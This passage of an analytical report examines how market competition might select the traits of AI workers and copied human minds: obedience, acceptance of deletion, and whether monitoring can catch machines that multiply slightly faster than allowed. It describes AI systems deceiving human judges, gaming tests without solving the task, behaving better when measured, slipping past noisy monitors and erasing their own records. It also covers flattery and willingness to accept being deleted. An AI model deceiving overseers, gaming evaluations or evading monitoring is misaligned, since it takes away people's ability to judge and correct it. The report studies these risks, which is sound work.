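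The weakest step is inferring the AI system's goals from the economy's. Developers reward models for completing tasks, not for raising GDP, and a firm in a fast-growing economy can buy an agent that only processes invoices. O'Neill and colleagues make the stronger point that markets supply goods according to people's ability to pay, not their needs. This is why a loss of wages is so serious in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

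A market economist would probably answer that growth is mostly the sum of what people choose to buy, and that harmful purchases should be dealt with by taxing the harm. O'Neill and colleagues already include such taxes among their policies. The economist could add that ending growth wouldn't stop firms from replacing workers, and would make it harder to compensate them. In the invented economy above, restoring workers' income takes a tax of 2% with growth and 56% without it.

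They would also disagree about planning. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might do the calculations whose difficulty has made planned economies inefficient, and that citizens could vote on the options it produced. The economist would reply that planners lack information as well as computing power, because people reveal what they value partly by what they give up to buy it. Not-for-profit AI companies would face a more immediate difficulty, because they would still have to pay for computing and so might fall behind profit-seeking rivals unless most countries adopted the same rules. But the economist's solution needs a government willing to tax AI companies on behalf of people it no longer depends on, and Drago and Laine doubt that a government would be willing to do this.

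### Whether AI workers obey, and whom

Carvalho opens with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. He suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers would take to stand for AI, could equally stand for the people who will control AI, and he asks who will control those people.

A developer can test whether an AI worker obeys by giving it instructions and watching what it does. Whom it obeys depends on who owns it, what the law forbids the owner to ask for, and whether anyone can vote the owner out. A developer could make its AI workers perfectly obedient and leave these matters unchanged, or make them worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people could refuse an order. Replacing them with perfectly obedient AI police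 would remove that possibility.

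## Whether selecting willing workers wrongs the workers

Obedience may matter to the AI worker as well as to the people around it. It is unsettled whether any present AI system has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for the system itself. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what makes anything conscious and whether something could have interests without being conscious. Asking the system doesn't help much, because models learn to talk from human writing and developers then train them in how to describe themselves. If customers prefer a model that says it enjoys the work, the market will supply one whether or not it enjoys anything.

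The earliest detailed forecasts were about copies of human minds, which partly avoids this difficulty. It is easier to believe that a copy of a person has interests, although people dispute that too. The forecasts are still useful for thinking about AI workers because they describe what could happen when employers can copy the workers they like and delete the others.

### Copying the most productive people

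A brain emulation, or "em", would be software that mimics the signals in a particular person's brain closely enough to have that person's habits and skills. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times.

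In a passage from the book that Econlib published, Hanson argues that the most skilled ems could then be as plentiful as any other kind, so skill would earn little extra pay. Firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost more. Once employers could choose among copies of about 1,000 people, with about 1,000 useful tweaks, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly four times the cost of the computer hardware and supporting utilities.

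Most of those wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state or Olympic gold medallists. Hanson expects them to be conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. He also expects them to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less, as people who get and keep power do now.

Employers would select for hard work by copying people who already work hard, so no one would have to instil a love of it. They could also select for willingness to be copied. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes for an online reading group, pointed out that this would take little selection if many people would happily create low-paid copies of themselves. Even if such people were rare, copies of a few of them could fill many jobs.

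### Accepting deletion

Hanson expects short-lived copies he calls "spurs" to do most of the work. A spur starts fresh, does a task that might take an hour, and then ends or retires. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the worker would learn nothing from the task. He thinks ems would see a spur's end as losing a memory they had chosen not to keep, rather than as death.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) explains why competition would favour workers who accept being copied and deleted. People's productivity varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An owner could save an emulated worker's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment for each short task. Deleting the copy afterwards would free the computer for another one. The owner could also try different teaching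 methods on thousands of copies, use the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

Shulman calls a group of related emulations (ems) a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. To see why such a group would do well, suppose that running an em costs 1 per hour, and that an em that refuses to be deleted works for 12 hours a day and rests for 12. It has to earn 2 per hour of work to cover its costs. A series of fresh copies that never need to rest costs only about 1 per hour of work. Once competition among such copies has pushed the price down to 1, the em that refuses deletion earns 12 a day but owes 24 for its hardware, so it can't keep running even if every employer likes it.

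Some people might accept deletion without much persuasion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He grants that the machine creates a successor, while a deleted em might leave behind only a sibling copied from the same original. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for their country, provided that other copies could take up their projects.

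Owners could also learn a worker's loyalties by putting copies of its saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, then replace each working copy before experience changed it. This would greatly reduce the cost of supervision, but the workers would never have a chance to change their minds about the work.

Shulman applied the argument to all intelligent software in a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. In some ways, AI workers already work like this. A developer can start a fresh copy from the same weights for each task and stop it when the task ends. Developers didn't have to find a model that accepted this, because they don't currently need a model's consent. The selection Shulman describes would begin to matter if some models resisted being stopped and buyers avoided them.

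### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson thinks the lives of ems could be good. Their wages would be low, but they needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. They could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, and retirement could be long and comfortable because an em costs very little to run slowly. He also thinks that productive people tend to be happier. He thinks the em world does well if we judge a world by how many of its inhabitants find their lives worth living.

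He knows many readers will find this future repellent. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares them to parents tempted to disown a child, and asks them to see the new era from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. He adds that if they still reject it, he can't confidently say they are wrong.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that employers who could copy anyone would copy the most "robot-like" people, who have little personal life and serve without complaint, so Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people would mostly fail. Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't use pain to motivate their ems. Free workers would quit if an employer tried this, but the slave labourers of Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany couldn't quit.

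In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work, and do little for work that requires careful thought or initiative. He adds that the slaves of those regimes were not known for their productivity. He accepts that ems might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but points out that people have varied in this before. For example, American, French and German men worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them.

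Caplan's two objections are in tension. He notes in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. If employers could copy the most docile people, they would have little reason to hurt the copies. The more likely danger is that the workers would lose most of what made their lives good without complaining.

### Which moods pay

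The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this danger in "Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?", a passage in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He warns against judging an em's happiness by how we would feel in its place. Owners could adjust an em's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so whether it was happy would depend on which moods were most productive.

Bostrom doesn't think we can learn much about the happiness of ems from that of people today, who average 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. Cheerfulness may have helped our ancestors by showing others that they were healthy and well liked, so evolution may have made us more cheerful than efficient work requires. Employers who didn't need that signal might get more from a worker who was anxious about making mistakes. He imagines someone running up a steep treadmill with no break until they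 die in 49 years. But if joyful eagerness were the most productive state, an economy of ems could be close to paradise. He claims only that we don't know which it would be.

Market selection would act on workers' moods as Alchian said it acts on firms' business practices. An owner who preferred happy workers could keep them only if their happiness reduced output little or not at all. Hanson partly answers this by assuming that brains are too complicated to change much. He expects ems to keep the main human capacities, perhaps with less inclination towards art, sex or parenting. Bostrom imagines owners with much finer control over their workers' minds. AI workers seem closer to Bostrom's case, because developers already train dispositions directly, although often with unintended side effects.

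Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two worse outcomes. In one, conscious workers do nothing but repetitive work, because play, friendship and humour no longer help anyone to compete. In the other, uploaded minds outsource more and more of their mental work, including arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody who could benefit from it.

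Minds that enjoy their lives might lose out by running out of resources and dying, or by surviving as a shrinking share of the population, much as people might remain well off while their share of the economy shrinks. The second outcome is far less bad, though Bostrom doubts it would last.

If AI workers were never conscious and couldn't have interests without consciousness, making them obedient would wrong nobody. The worst outcome would then be that they replaced beings who can enjoy things. But if a worker suffered without showing it, it would be wronged, and the wrong would not appear in sales figures.

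### Designing someone who wants to serve

Suppose developers could solve all these problems and build an AI worker that is conscious, is as capable as a person, and sincerely likes its work. It enjoys reconciling accounts as some people enjoy crosswords, and it would choose the same job again. Bostrom notes that a world of contented workers might still be objectionable on other grounds, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be.

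The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that making a willing worker can be permissible. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), he answers the objection that it would be as bad as genetically engineering human beings to be eager servants. He argues that few ethical theories can easily explain why even the genetic engineering would be wrong, and that their explanations don't carry over to robots. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), he extends the defence to people, whether artificial or organic, who by nature want to do tasks we find unpleasant.

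Slavery forces people to act against their own desires, but the contented accounts worker is doing what it wants. It didn't choose to want this, but we didn't choose our basic desires either. Nor can it complain that its maker took away a freer life, because without this design the maker would have made a different worker, or none. This is a familiar puzzle in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with creating new beings, and Petersen thinks the willing robot shows how deep it is.

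His defence works best for a worker that likes a particular task. Buyers of a general-purpose AI worker want one that is ready to do whatever they ask. If the accounts worker's main desire is to please its employer, the employer decides what the worker will want tomorrow, including whether it will want something that hurts it.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI system deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, its makers should give it self-respect, meaning a proper sense of its own worth. They especially worry that people will be tempted to build AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators' benefit. They think something is wrong with an AI that would happily die flying into the Sun to collect a little scientific data.

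Under this objection, the accounts worker can like accounts and still have self-respect. Whether it does depends on how it would respond if the work began to harm it. If it would object, or at least weigh the harm against the purpose of the work, it seems to have self-respect. If it would accept serious harm to save its employer a few pounds, it lacks self-respect, even if it sincerely enjoys the work.

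Shulman's superorganisms are a harder case. A worker might accept deletion because it thinks a copy made last night carries on its life, a view of survival that many philosophers share. Another might accept it because it thinks its own life is worth nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection applies clearly only to the second worker. But both save the employer the same money, so competition would favour them equally, and an employer would have no commercial reason to find out which one it had.

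Adam Bales makes a different objection in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A worker's sincere enjoyment of the work doesn't settle the matter, because the objection is partly about how it came to like the work. Even if it had self-respect, enjoyed every day and refused to harm itself, its maker would still have decided what it should care about in order to get a servant.

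The natural reply is Petersen's point that nobody chooses their basic desires. The dispute is then about whether it matters that another agent chose the workers' desires. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, but it had no purpose in doing so. Many people would be troubled by a parent who raised a child solely to work in the family shop, even if the child grew up to love the shop. But the child also had other influences and could have rebelled. A developer could deny its workers both, which is probably the strongest reason to treat the two cases differently.

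The objection from autonomy is weaker for Hanson's ems than for AI workers. A scanned workaholic came to love work in an ordinary human life, and employers only chose whom to copy, whereas developers train preferences into AI workers. The case of buyers who merely keep the agents they like falls somewhere in between. No single buyer designs a servant, but buyers' combined spending funds the next one, and a developer that trains its models to suit them is domesticating the models much as a breeder domesticates dogs.

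Schwitzgebel and Garza would also give AI with the same moral standing as humans the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might selfishly impose. This would answer much of the objection from autonomy, because the accounts worker could find that it preferred a different kind of work. The same freedom would make it less useful to a firm that had paid for accounting.

### Pay and the right to quit

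Human workers are protected partly by law, and the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AI some of the same rights, mainly for human safety rather than for the AI's welfare. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider future AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals people don't share. They argue that these systems and humans would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

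Suppose two sides each get a payoff of 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Now suppose that peace also allows trade worth 4 to each side, which raises the payoff from mutual peace to 7. A side that expects peace then does better by keeping it (7 instead of 5), but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

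Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety, because it gives humans and AI systems nothing to trade. Hendrycks advises against AI rights because they could stop people from removing dangerous systems. Trade also helps only if the AI system wants something that property can buy, and an AI worker that wanted only to finish its invoices would have little use for a salary.

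Paying workers might not by itself do much to change which ones the market selects. Hanson's ems mostly earn wages, but competition still drives wages towards the cost of hardware and favours ems that work 12 hours a day. He thinks slavery would be possible in such a world but would earn owners little, because an owner who took a worker's whole wage would still have to pay for its hardware. In *The Future of Slavery*, he separates control over someone's income from control over their actions and their pain. In a very competitive market, a right to one's income may be worth almost nothing, while control over one's actions and pain could still matter a great deal.

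Property rights could also change who decides which workers multiply. At present, a developer copies the models that earn it money. If AI workers owned their earnings and could spend them on running more copies of themselves, the workers most eager to multiply would spread. A reform meant to make AI safer could then produce the feral systems that Boudry and Friederich fear. Rights to own and contract needn't include a right to copy oneself, but someone would have to enforce that limit. Bostrom points out that a guaranteed income for digital minds that could reproduce without limit would soon bankrupt whoever paid it.

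The right to quit would protect workers more. Caplan's argument about pain depends on workers being unable to leave. If they could leave, an employer who hurt them would lose them. Bostrom wants an "escape hatch" for digital workers whose lives become worse than not existing, and Hanson expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide.

A right to quit protects workers only if some of them would use it. Suppose decent conditions cost a firm 5 per job, and 30% of the AI models on sale would quit without them. A firm with human staff would compare the 5 with the cost of recruiting and training replacements, and might well decide to provide decent conditions. A firm buying AI could choose one of the other 70% and copy it into every job for almost nothing. It would pay for decent conditions only if the models that would otherwise quit did work worth at least 5 more per job. Developers would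 notice that models that quit didn't sell, and train the tendency out. AI workers might then all have a legal right to quit that none of them wanted to use.

This could be harmless if the conditions didn't hurt the remaining workers. But if the conditions did hurt them, and training had removed only their wish to leave, the right would make their situation look better than it was. To prevent this, the law would have to limit what developers may train into a worker as well as what employers may do to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza's rules about self-respect and freedom would do roughly that.

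Such rules would be hard to reconcile with AI safety. A worker free to reconsider its values might come to value something dangerous, and a worker that could refuse to be deleted would be harder to remove. Caplan ends his review by hoping that the age of ems arrives, because he expects selection for docility to make ems harmless to people. Schwitzgebel and Garza would avoid some of these conflicts by not building systems whose moral status is unclear. Buyers have little reason to insist on this, since a worker's unclear moral status doesn't make its work any worse.

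## Can prices discipline AI that buyers cannot see into?

Cowen expects customers to cancel a model that serves them badly, and a firm that bears the cost of leaks has reason to avoid an agent that leaks. Both arguments assume that buyers can tell what an AI worker does. The first welfare theorem in economics is roughly that if people and firms can trade everything that matters to them at prices none of them can influence, the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. This doesn't require anyone to be kind. A baker who wastes flour has to pay for it, which is usually enough to discourage waste.

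*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether the theorem still holds when firms automate production with AI that also helps to make more AI. It does if buyers know exactly what each system will do. If their knowledge is even slightly imperfect, an efficient outcome still exists but is unstable, and in the only stable outcome people get nothing. The AI in this model helps people to produce things, rather than competing with them directly as in Hendrycks's account, and the problem arises because it also helps to make more AI.

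### An economy of self-copying machines

The model economy uses hardware and electricity to produce output. Firms can turn each unit of output into a consumer good or a new unit of hardware. Production uses up the hardware, so some of the output has to replace it. People own the firms and the fixed supply of electricity. An efficient economy gives people as many consumer goods as possible after replacing the hardware.

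In an example invented for this report, *H* units of hardware that share all the electricity produce 4*H* / (1 + *H*) units of output.

| Units of hardware | Output | Needed to replace the hardware | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one unit of hardware. Each unit beyond that adds less output than is needed to replace it. With three units, the economy's entire output goes to replacing hardware.

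In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine is a unit of hardware together with its AI, the software that controls what the hardware makes. Each machine first makes *h* copies of itself, software included, and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. The efficient value of *h* is 1, because a machine with *h* = 1 replaces itself and then works only for people. Firms can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it, which Ely and Szentes think is a best case for humans.

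An outcome is evolutionarily stable if a small number of slightly different machines can't overturn it by multiplying faster. Suppose a copying error creates a few deviants, machines whose *h* differs from the usual one. Ordinary machines make exactly one copy each, since otherwise their number would change. The deviants therefore spread if they average more than one surviving copy each.

### Seeing everything and seeing nothing

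Buyers who know every machine's software can pay different prices for different machines. Suppose they pay 1 for a machine with an *h* of 1 or less, and nothing for a machine with a higher *h*. In the example, a unit of electricity costs 1 and lets a machine produce 2 units of output. A deviant with an *h* of 1.5 would use that electricity to make 1.5 copies, which nobody will pay for, and 0.5 consumer goods. The goods don't cover the cost of the electricity, so the owner leaves the deviant unplugged and it makes no copies.

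Other prices are possible, though. If buyers paid 1 for every machine regardless of its software, the deviant's output would sell for 2, like everyone else's, so firms would be willing to run it and it would spread. Ely and Szentes show that perfect transparency makes a stable efficient outcome possible, but it doesn't guarantee one.

If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The deviant makes 1.5 copies per generation, and its owner has no reason to object as long as a copy sells for as much as a consumer good. The efficient outcome therefore can't last. The only stable outcome is the one in the last row of the table, where each machine produces one unit of output and uses it to make a copy.

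Electricity and machines are both free in this outcome, yet nobody can use them profitably, because the machines have such a high *h* that extra electricity would only yield more machines. A machine with an *h* of 1 would be very profitable if it had plenty of free electricity, since it would make one copy and then consumer goods. But buyers can't pick it out, so it gets the same small ration of electricity as the others and makes nothing for people.

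### Why a little noise is enough

Most real buyers know something about what they are buying. In Ely and Szentes's third case, buyers see a reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, which is off by a random error of at most *a*.

A machine that makes one copy can give any reading from 1 − *a* to 1 + *a*. Buyers expect only such machines, so they pay the same price for any reading in that range. A reading above 1 + *a* must come from a deviant. Ely and Szentes assume that none of the deviant's copies survive such a reading, which is the assumption least favourable to the deviant.

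Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is at most *x*. A deviant that makes *h* copies escapes detection with probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*), so its average number of surviving copies is at least:

*h* · *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

This equals 1 when *h* is 1. To see whether it rises as *h* increases, we differentiate it:

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* · *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

Here *g* is the density of the errors, or how common each size of error is. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. When *h* is just above 1, the first term is almost 1. The second is almost 0, because buyers catch such a machine only when the error is close to its maximum. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so errors become vanishingly rare as they approach the maximum. The expression is therefore positive, and a machine that makes slightly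 more than one copy multiplies faster than the rest.

For many error distributions, the gain from deviating is first order and the chance of detection is second order, so a machine with a tenth as many extra copies has a tenth of the advantage but only a hundredth of the risk. This holds however small *a* is, unless it is zero. In the simple model used to answer Cowen, people caught a fixed share of self-serving workers, which kept such workers rare if the share was large. Here the chance of detection depends on how far a machine deviates, so there is always a deviation small enough that the gain outweighs the risk.

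### How fast a deviant would spread

Ely and Szentes don't calculate how long this would take, so this example is the report's own. Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and that the errors are triangular, meaning that they become steadily rarer as they get larger and never exceed 0.1. The probability of detecting a deviant that makes *d* extra copies is then *d*² / (2*a*²).

| Copies the deviant makes | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
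|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | +0.37% |
| 1.0099 | 0.49% | +0.50% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |

The most successful deviant makes about 1.0099 copies and grows by about 0.5% per generation. If prices stayed fixed, it would take about 1,400 generations to go from 0.1% of all machines to half. That is 350 years if a generation lasts three months, and about two months if it lasts an hour.

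Better monitoring slows the process a lot. When *a* is small, the best growth rate is about *a*² / 2, so halving the error quarters the rate. At *a* = 0.05, the same takeover would take about 5,500 generations. The theorem holds for any error, however small, but with a tiny error people might have centuries to notice that something was wrong.

Assuming fixed prices is reasonable only while deviants are rare. As deviants became common, buyers would have reason to pay less for machines with suspiciously high readings, even readings that an ordinary machine could produce. Ely and Szentes compare the outcomes the economy could settle into but don't trace the path between them.

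The proof also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a deviant that made 1% more copies would have a 5% chance of detection and would average 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96 surviving copies. With errors this narrow, the lower bound never exceeds 1 for any deviant, so the proof of instability fails. The efficient outcome could still be unstable, because the bound assumes that buyers get rid of all the copies of a machine they catch. If they only paid a little less for those copies, deviants might still spread. In practice, very large measurement errors are usually rarer than small ones, so Ely and Szentes's assumption seems more natural.

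### Copying, tracing and recall

The deviant's advantage is so small that it depends on nearly perfect copying. In the example with triangular errors, the lower bound on its growth would fall below 1 if one copy in 200 lost the trait and reverted to an *h* of 1. Copies of a model's weights are exact, but developers retrain each new generation of models, and retraining could easily erase a slight tendency. AI workers also don't currently install themselves on new hardware, and people decide how many copies to run.

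Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, drops the assumption that AI systems copy themselves. In his model, each system designs its successors, which may be very different from it, and people decide how much computing each system gets. That amount is the system's fitness. Fitness needn't rise over time, since a system might keep designing successors worse than itself. But if fitness has a limit and every system has at least some chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, fitness approaches the highest level that any reachable design could have.

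People would like fitness to reflect how useful a system is. Harris shows that if a system can add to its fitness by fooling human judges, selection favours deception as well as ability. For example, suppose one system earns 10 points for real ability, and another earns 9 for real ability and 3 for a false impression. The second gets more computing even though it is worse. Harris suggests awarding computing for performance on well-defined computational tasks instead, where there is no judge to fool. Even then, a high score wouldn't protect people from a system that could do unlimited harm in some way the score didn't measure. So a bad outcome can happen without exact copying, but only if people are worse at judging the systems than they think.

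Ely and Szentes also assume that buyers see one reading for each sale and can't combine readings from related machines. If buyers could tell which machines ran the same software, they could average those readings and learn much more. In the example, the average of 400 readings would typically be wrong by only about 0.002, so the best deviant, which makes 0.0099 extra copies, would stand out clearly. Customers of an AI developer are in a good position to do this, because they often use exactly the same model. But averaging removes only random errors, so it wouldn't help if a model behaved better whenever someone was measuring it.

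Tracing would also make recall possible. When buyers in the model catch a deviant, its relatives keep operating. If there were 1,000 of the best deviants, buyers would catch about five in each generation, with a less than 1% chance of catching none. If they could trace one to its software and withdraw every machine that ran it, the deviants would be gone long before they made up half the economy. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in much this way, within days. A developer can't do this with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or with a fault it hasn't connected to a particular version.

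Hadfield and Koh point out that markets already have ways of tracing people and companies, so that plaintiffs know whom to sue and credit agencies know whose debts they are recording. AI agents have no equivalent system of identity and registration. Hadfield and Koh think agents will need one, but warn that permanent records might lead buyers to concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable histories, and that agents might be able to erase or falsify their records.

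### What else people could do

In the model, people control only the electricity. No developer watches the machines, retrains the ones that misbehave or designs a better *h*. The model therefore doesn't describe the present AI industry well, since developers change their models' dispositions all the time. It is closer to what might happen if people stopped designing AI systems themselves, which Boudry and Friederich call the feral situation. But the breeder they describe has a similar problem, because a breeder can't breed out a trait they can't see.

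Cowen had asked for a model of such claims. In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed Ely and Szentes's model but wanted to change three of its assumptions. One is constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much hardware and electricity produces twice as much output. Cowen suggested that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That might eventually leave people with something to consume, but it seems less likely to stop the first deviants, which make only about 1% more copies than other machines.

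Cowen also repeated his call for better contracts, since people in the model can respond to a deviant they detect only by destroying it. But a machine's *h* is a fixed number, so a contract could influence only the firm that sells the machine, perhaps through a warranty that pays the buyer if later readings look suspicious. He also suggested that deviants might multiply at the expense of other machines rather than people. This could happen if different machines needed different inputs, but in Ely and Szentes's economy they all use the same electricity.

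### Agents that respond to prices

Prices could be more effective if the AI responded to them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent with two aims, the firm's profit and a score on an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. The agent splits its computing capacity between useful work and the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows about both aims but can't enforce a particular split.

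If all the agents in the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more valuable. Because the agents put some weight on profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. In Pinter's illustrative example, diverting a fifth of all capacity would make the last unit of useful AI work worth about 20% more.

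Diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm at once. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a reminder that an agent can damage systems outside its own firm. A shared loss reduces profits but not the agents' test scores, so it makes useful work less attractive. In his severe example, the loss destroys 99% of output. If agents diverted a fifth of capacity, a loss would have a 63% chance of happening and firms could expect to keep only 37% of their income. That expected drop in income easily outweighs the 20% gain from lower wages.

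The same economy can therefore settle in very different states. In one, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the probability of a loss is about 14%. In another, they divert about 87% and a loss is almost certain, so agents have little reason to do useful work. A third state lies in between, at about 35%, but a small change in agents' expectations would push the economy away from it.

Pinter's result is more hopeful than Ely and Szentes's because his agents change their behavior when prices change, while a machine's *h* in Ely and Szentes's model stays the same. He also assumes that the agents' aims stay fixed, so firms don't gradually replace agents that care about profit with agents that care less. If firms did this and buyers couldn't tell the two apart, Ely and Szentes's argument would presumably apply to concern for profit as well.

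Firms in Pinter's model can pay to verify what their agents do, but verification doesn't always make people better off. When every firm verifies more, useful output and wages rise, but the higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement. Firms do better if they all move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. A single firm has less reason to do this, because other firms get much of the benefit of lowering the shared risk.

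### When AI does the buying

The first welfare theorem also assumes that buyers choose what they want. Hadfield and Koh consider markets where AI agents shop for people, and where the agents' goals come from commercial training and may differ from their users' goals. Hadfield and Koh expect two distortions. People may get the wrong goods at the going prices, as if they had made a mistake themselves. These mistakes may also change the prices, which then no longer reflect what people want.

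The second distortion disappears if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge what a product is worth to their user by £10, at random in either direction. Their average mistake will be about 10p. If they all run on the same model and it overrates the product by £10, the average mistake will be £10 and the price will probably rise. Shared mistakes seem likely when many people use the same few models, and a developer could create them deliberately by training its agents to favour certain marketplaces.

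Hadfield and Koh worry that these failures could be worse if AI is also involved in production, and they call Ely and Szentes's result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. But the shopping problem could arise without self-copying machines or a long process of selection, as soon as enough people let similar agents buy things for them.

### What buyers can see now

Researchers at Stanford University score the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most AI workers run, by how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing they used for training. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains,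 so the low average is more informative. The 13 companies formed three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest (Stanford, 2025).

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The five companies that released open-weight models scored higher overall than the eight that didn't, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half.

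The index measures disclosure, which is different from knowing what a model will do. A firm choosing an agent to process invoices cares more about how often the agent makes mistakes or exceeds its authority than about how many parameters the model has, and it can learn some of this by trying the agent out. A developer could publish everything about a model and still be unable to predict its behaviour. Hadfield and Koh call advanced models "doubly-inscrutable", because nobody fully understands how such large networks work and the companies keep their training secret. Regulators can often judge a car by testing the finished product, but Hadfield and Koh think regulators of AI will also need to see the data and training methods.

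Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives. If buyers paid much more for models they could see into, one would expect an industry-wide incentive to disclose.

Buyers' own checks may also be getting weaker. This happened at the software company He and colleagues studied, which came to rely on AI tools for much of its reviewing. In Ely and Szentes's terms, the error in the readings could grow even as the number of readings rises.

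Reliable figures for the kind of misconduct in these models are also scarce. To get plausible values for his model, Pinter asked frontier AI models. Their central answers implied that agents divert between 1% and 7% of their capacity, with a probability of a shared loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. He treats this as exploratory and suggests measuring how much capacity AI agents really divert as a possible next step.

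## Which traits win when AI agents compete for work

Reliable figures on misconduct by real AI workers are scarce, so several research groups have built small simulated markets to see which agents make money. An agent might do well because of its capabilities, meaning its skill at the work, or because of its dispositions, such as a willingness to lie to customers or a refusal to undercut a rival. Skill should be profitable in almost any market, but it is much less clear whether honesty is. A simulation can help answer that only if its agents have a chance to be dishonest, and in some of these simulations they don't.

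### Agents that hire each other

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) sets up a market of 25 AI agents that hire one another. The agents run on five inexpensive models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent has one of five skills, such as coding or document work. They trade 234 tasks from existing benchmarks, of which 47 are professional tasks and the rest involve querying data or calling software functions.

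Liu and colleagues ran a market of AI agents ten times, for 24 rounds each. Every agent was both a customer and a contractor. It received tasks that it wasn't allowed to do itself and posted them to the market. Other agents each submitted a price and a short proposal without seeing the competing bids, and the customer picked one. The contractor paid for its own computing and chose how capable a model to use, so it earned more if it got away with a cheap one. When the work came back, the customer had to pay half the agreed price and could choose whether to pay the rest. It could read the work but couldn't see the benchmark's score. The market kept a record of how fairly each agent had paid and how fully others had paid it. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, and the copy inherited its parent's model and skill.

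Trade raised the surplus per completed task, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of computing, to 1.58 times what it was when each agent did its own tasks. Part of the reason is presumably that a task could go to an agent with the right skill. Wealth was also a little more equal.

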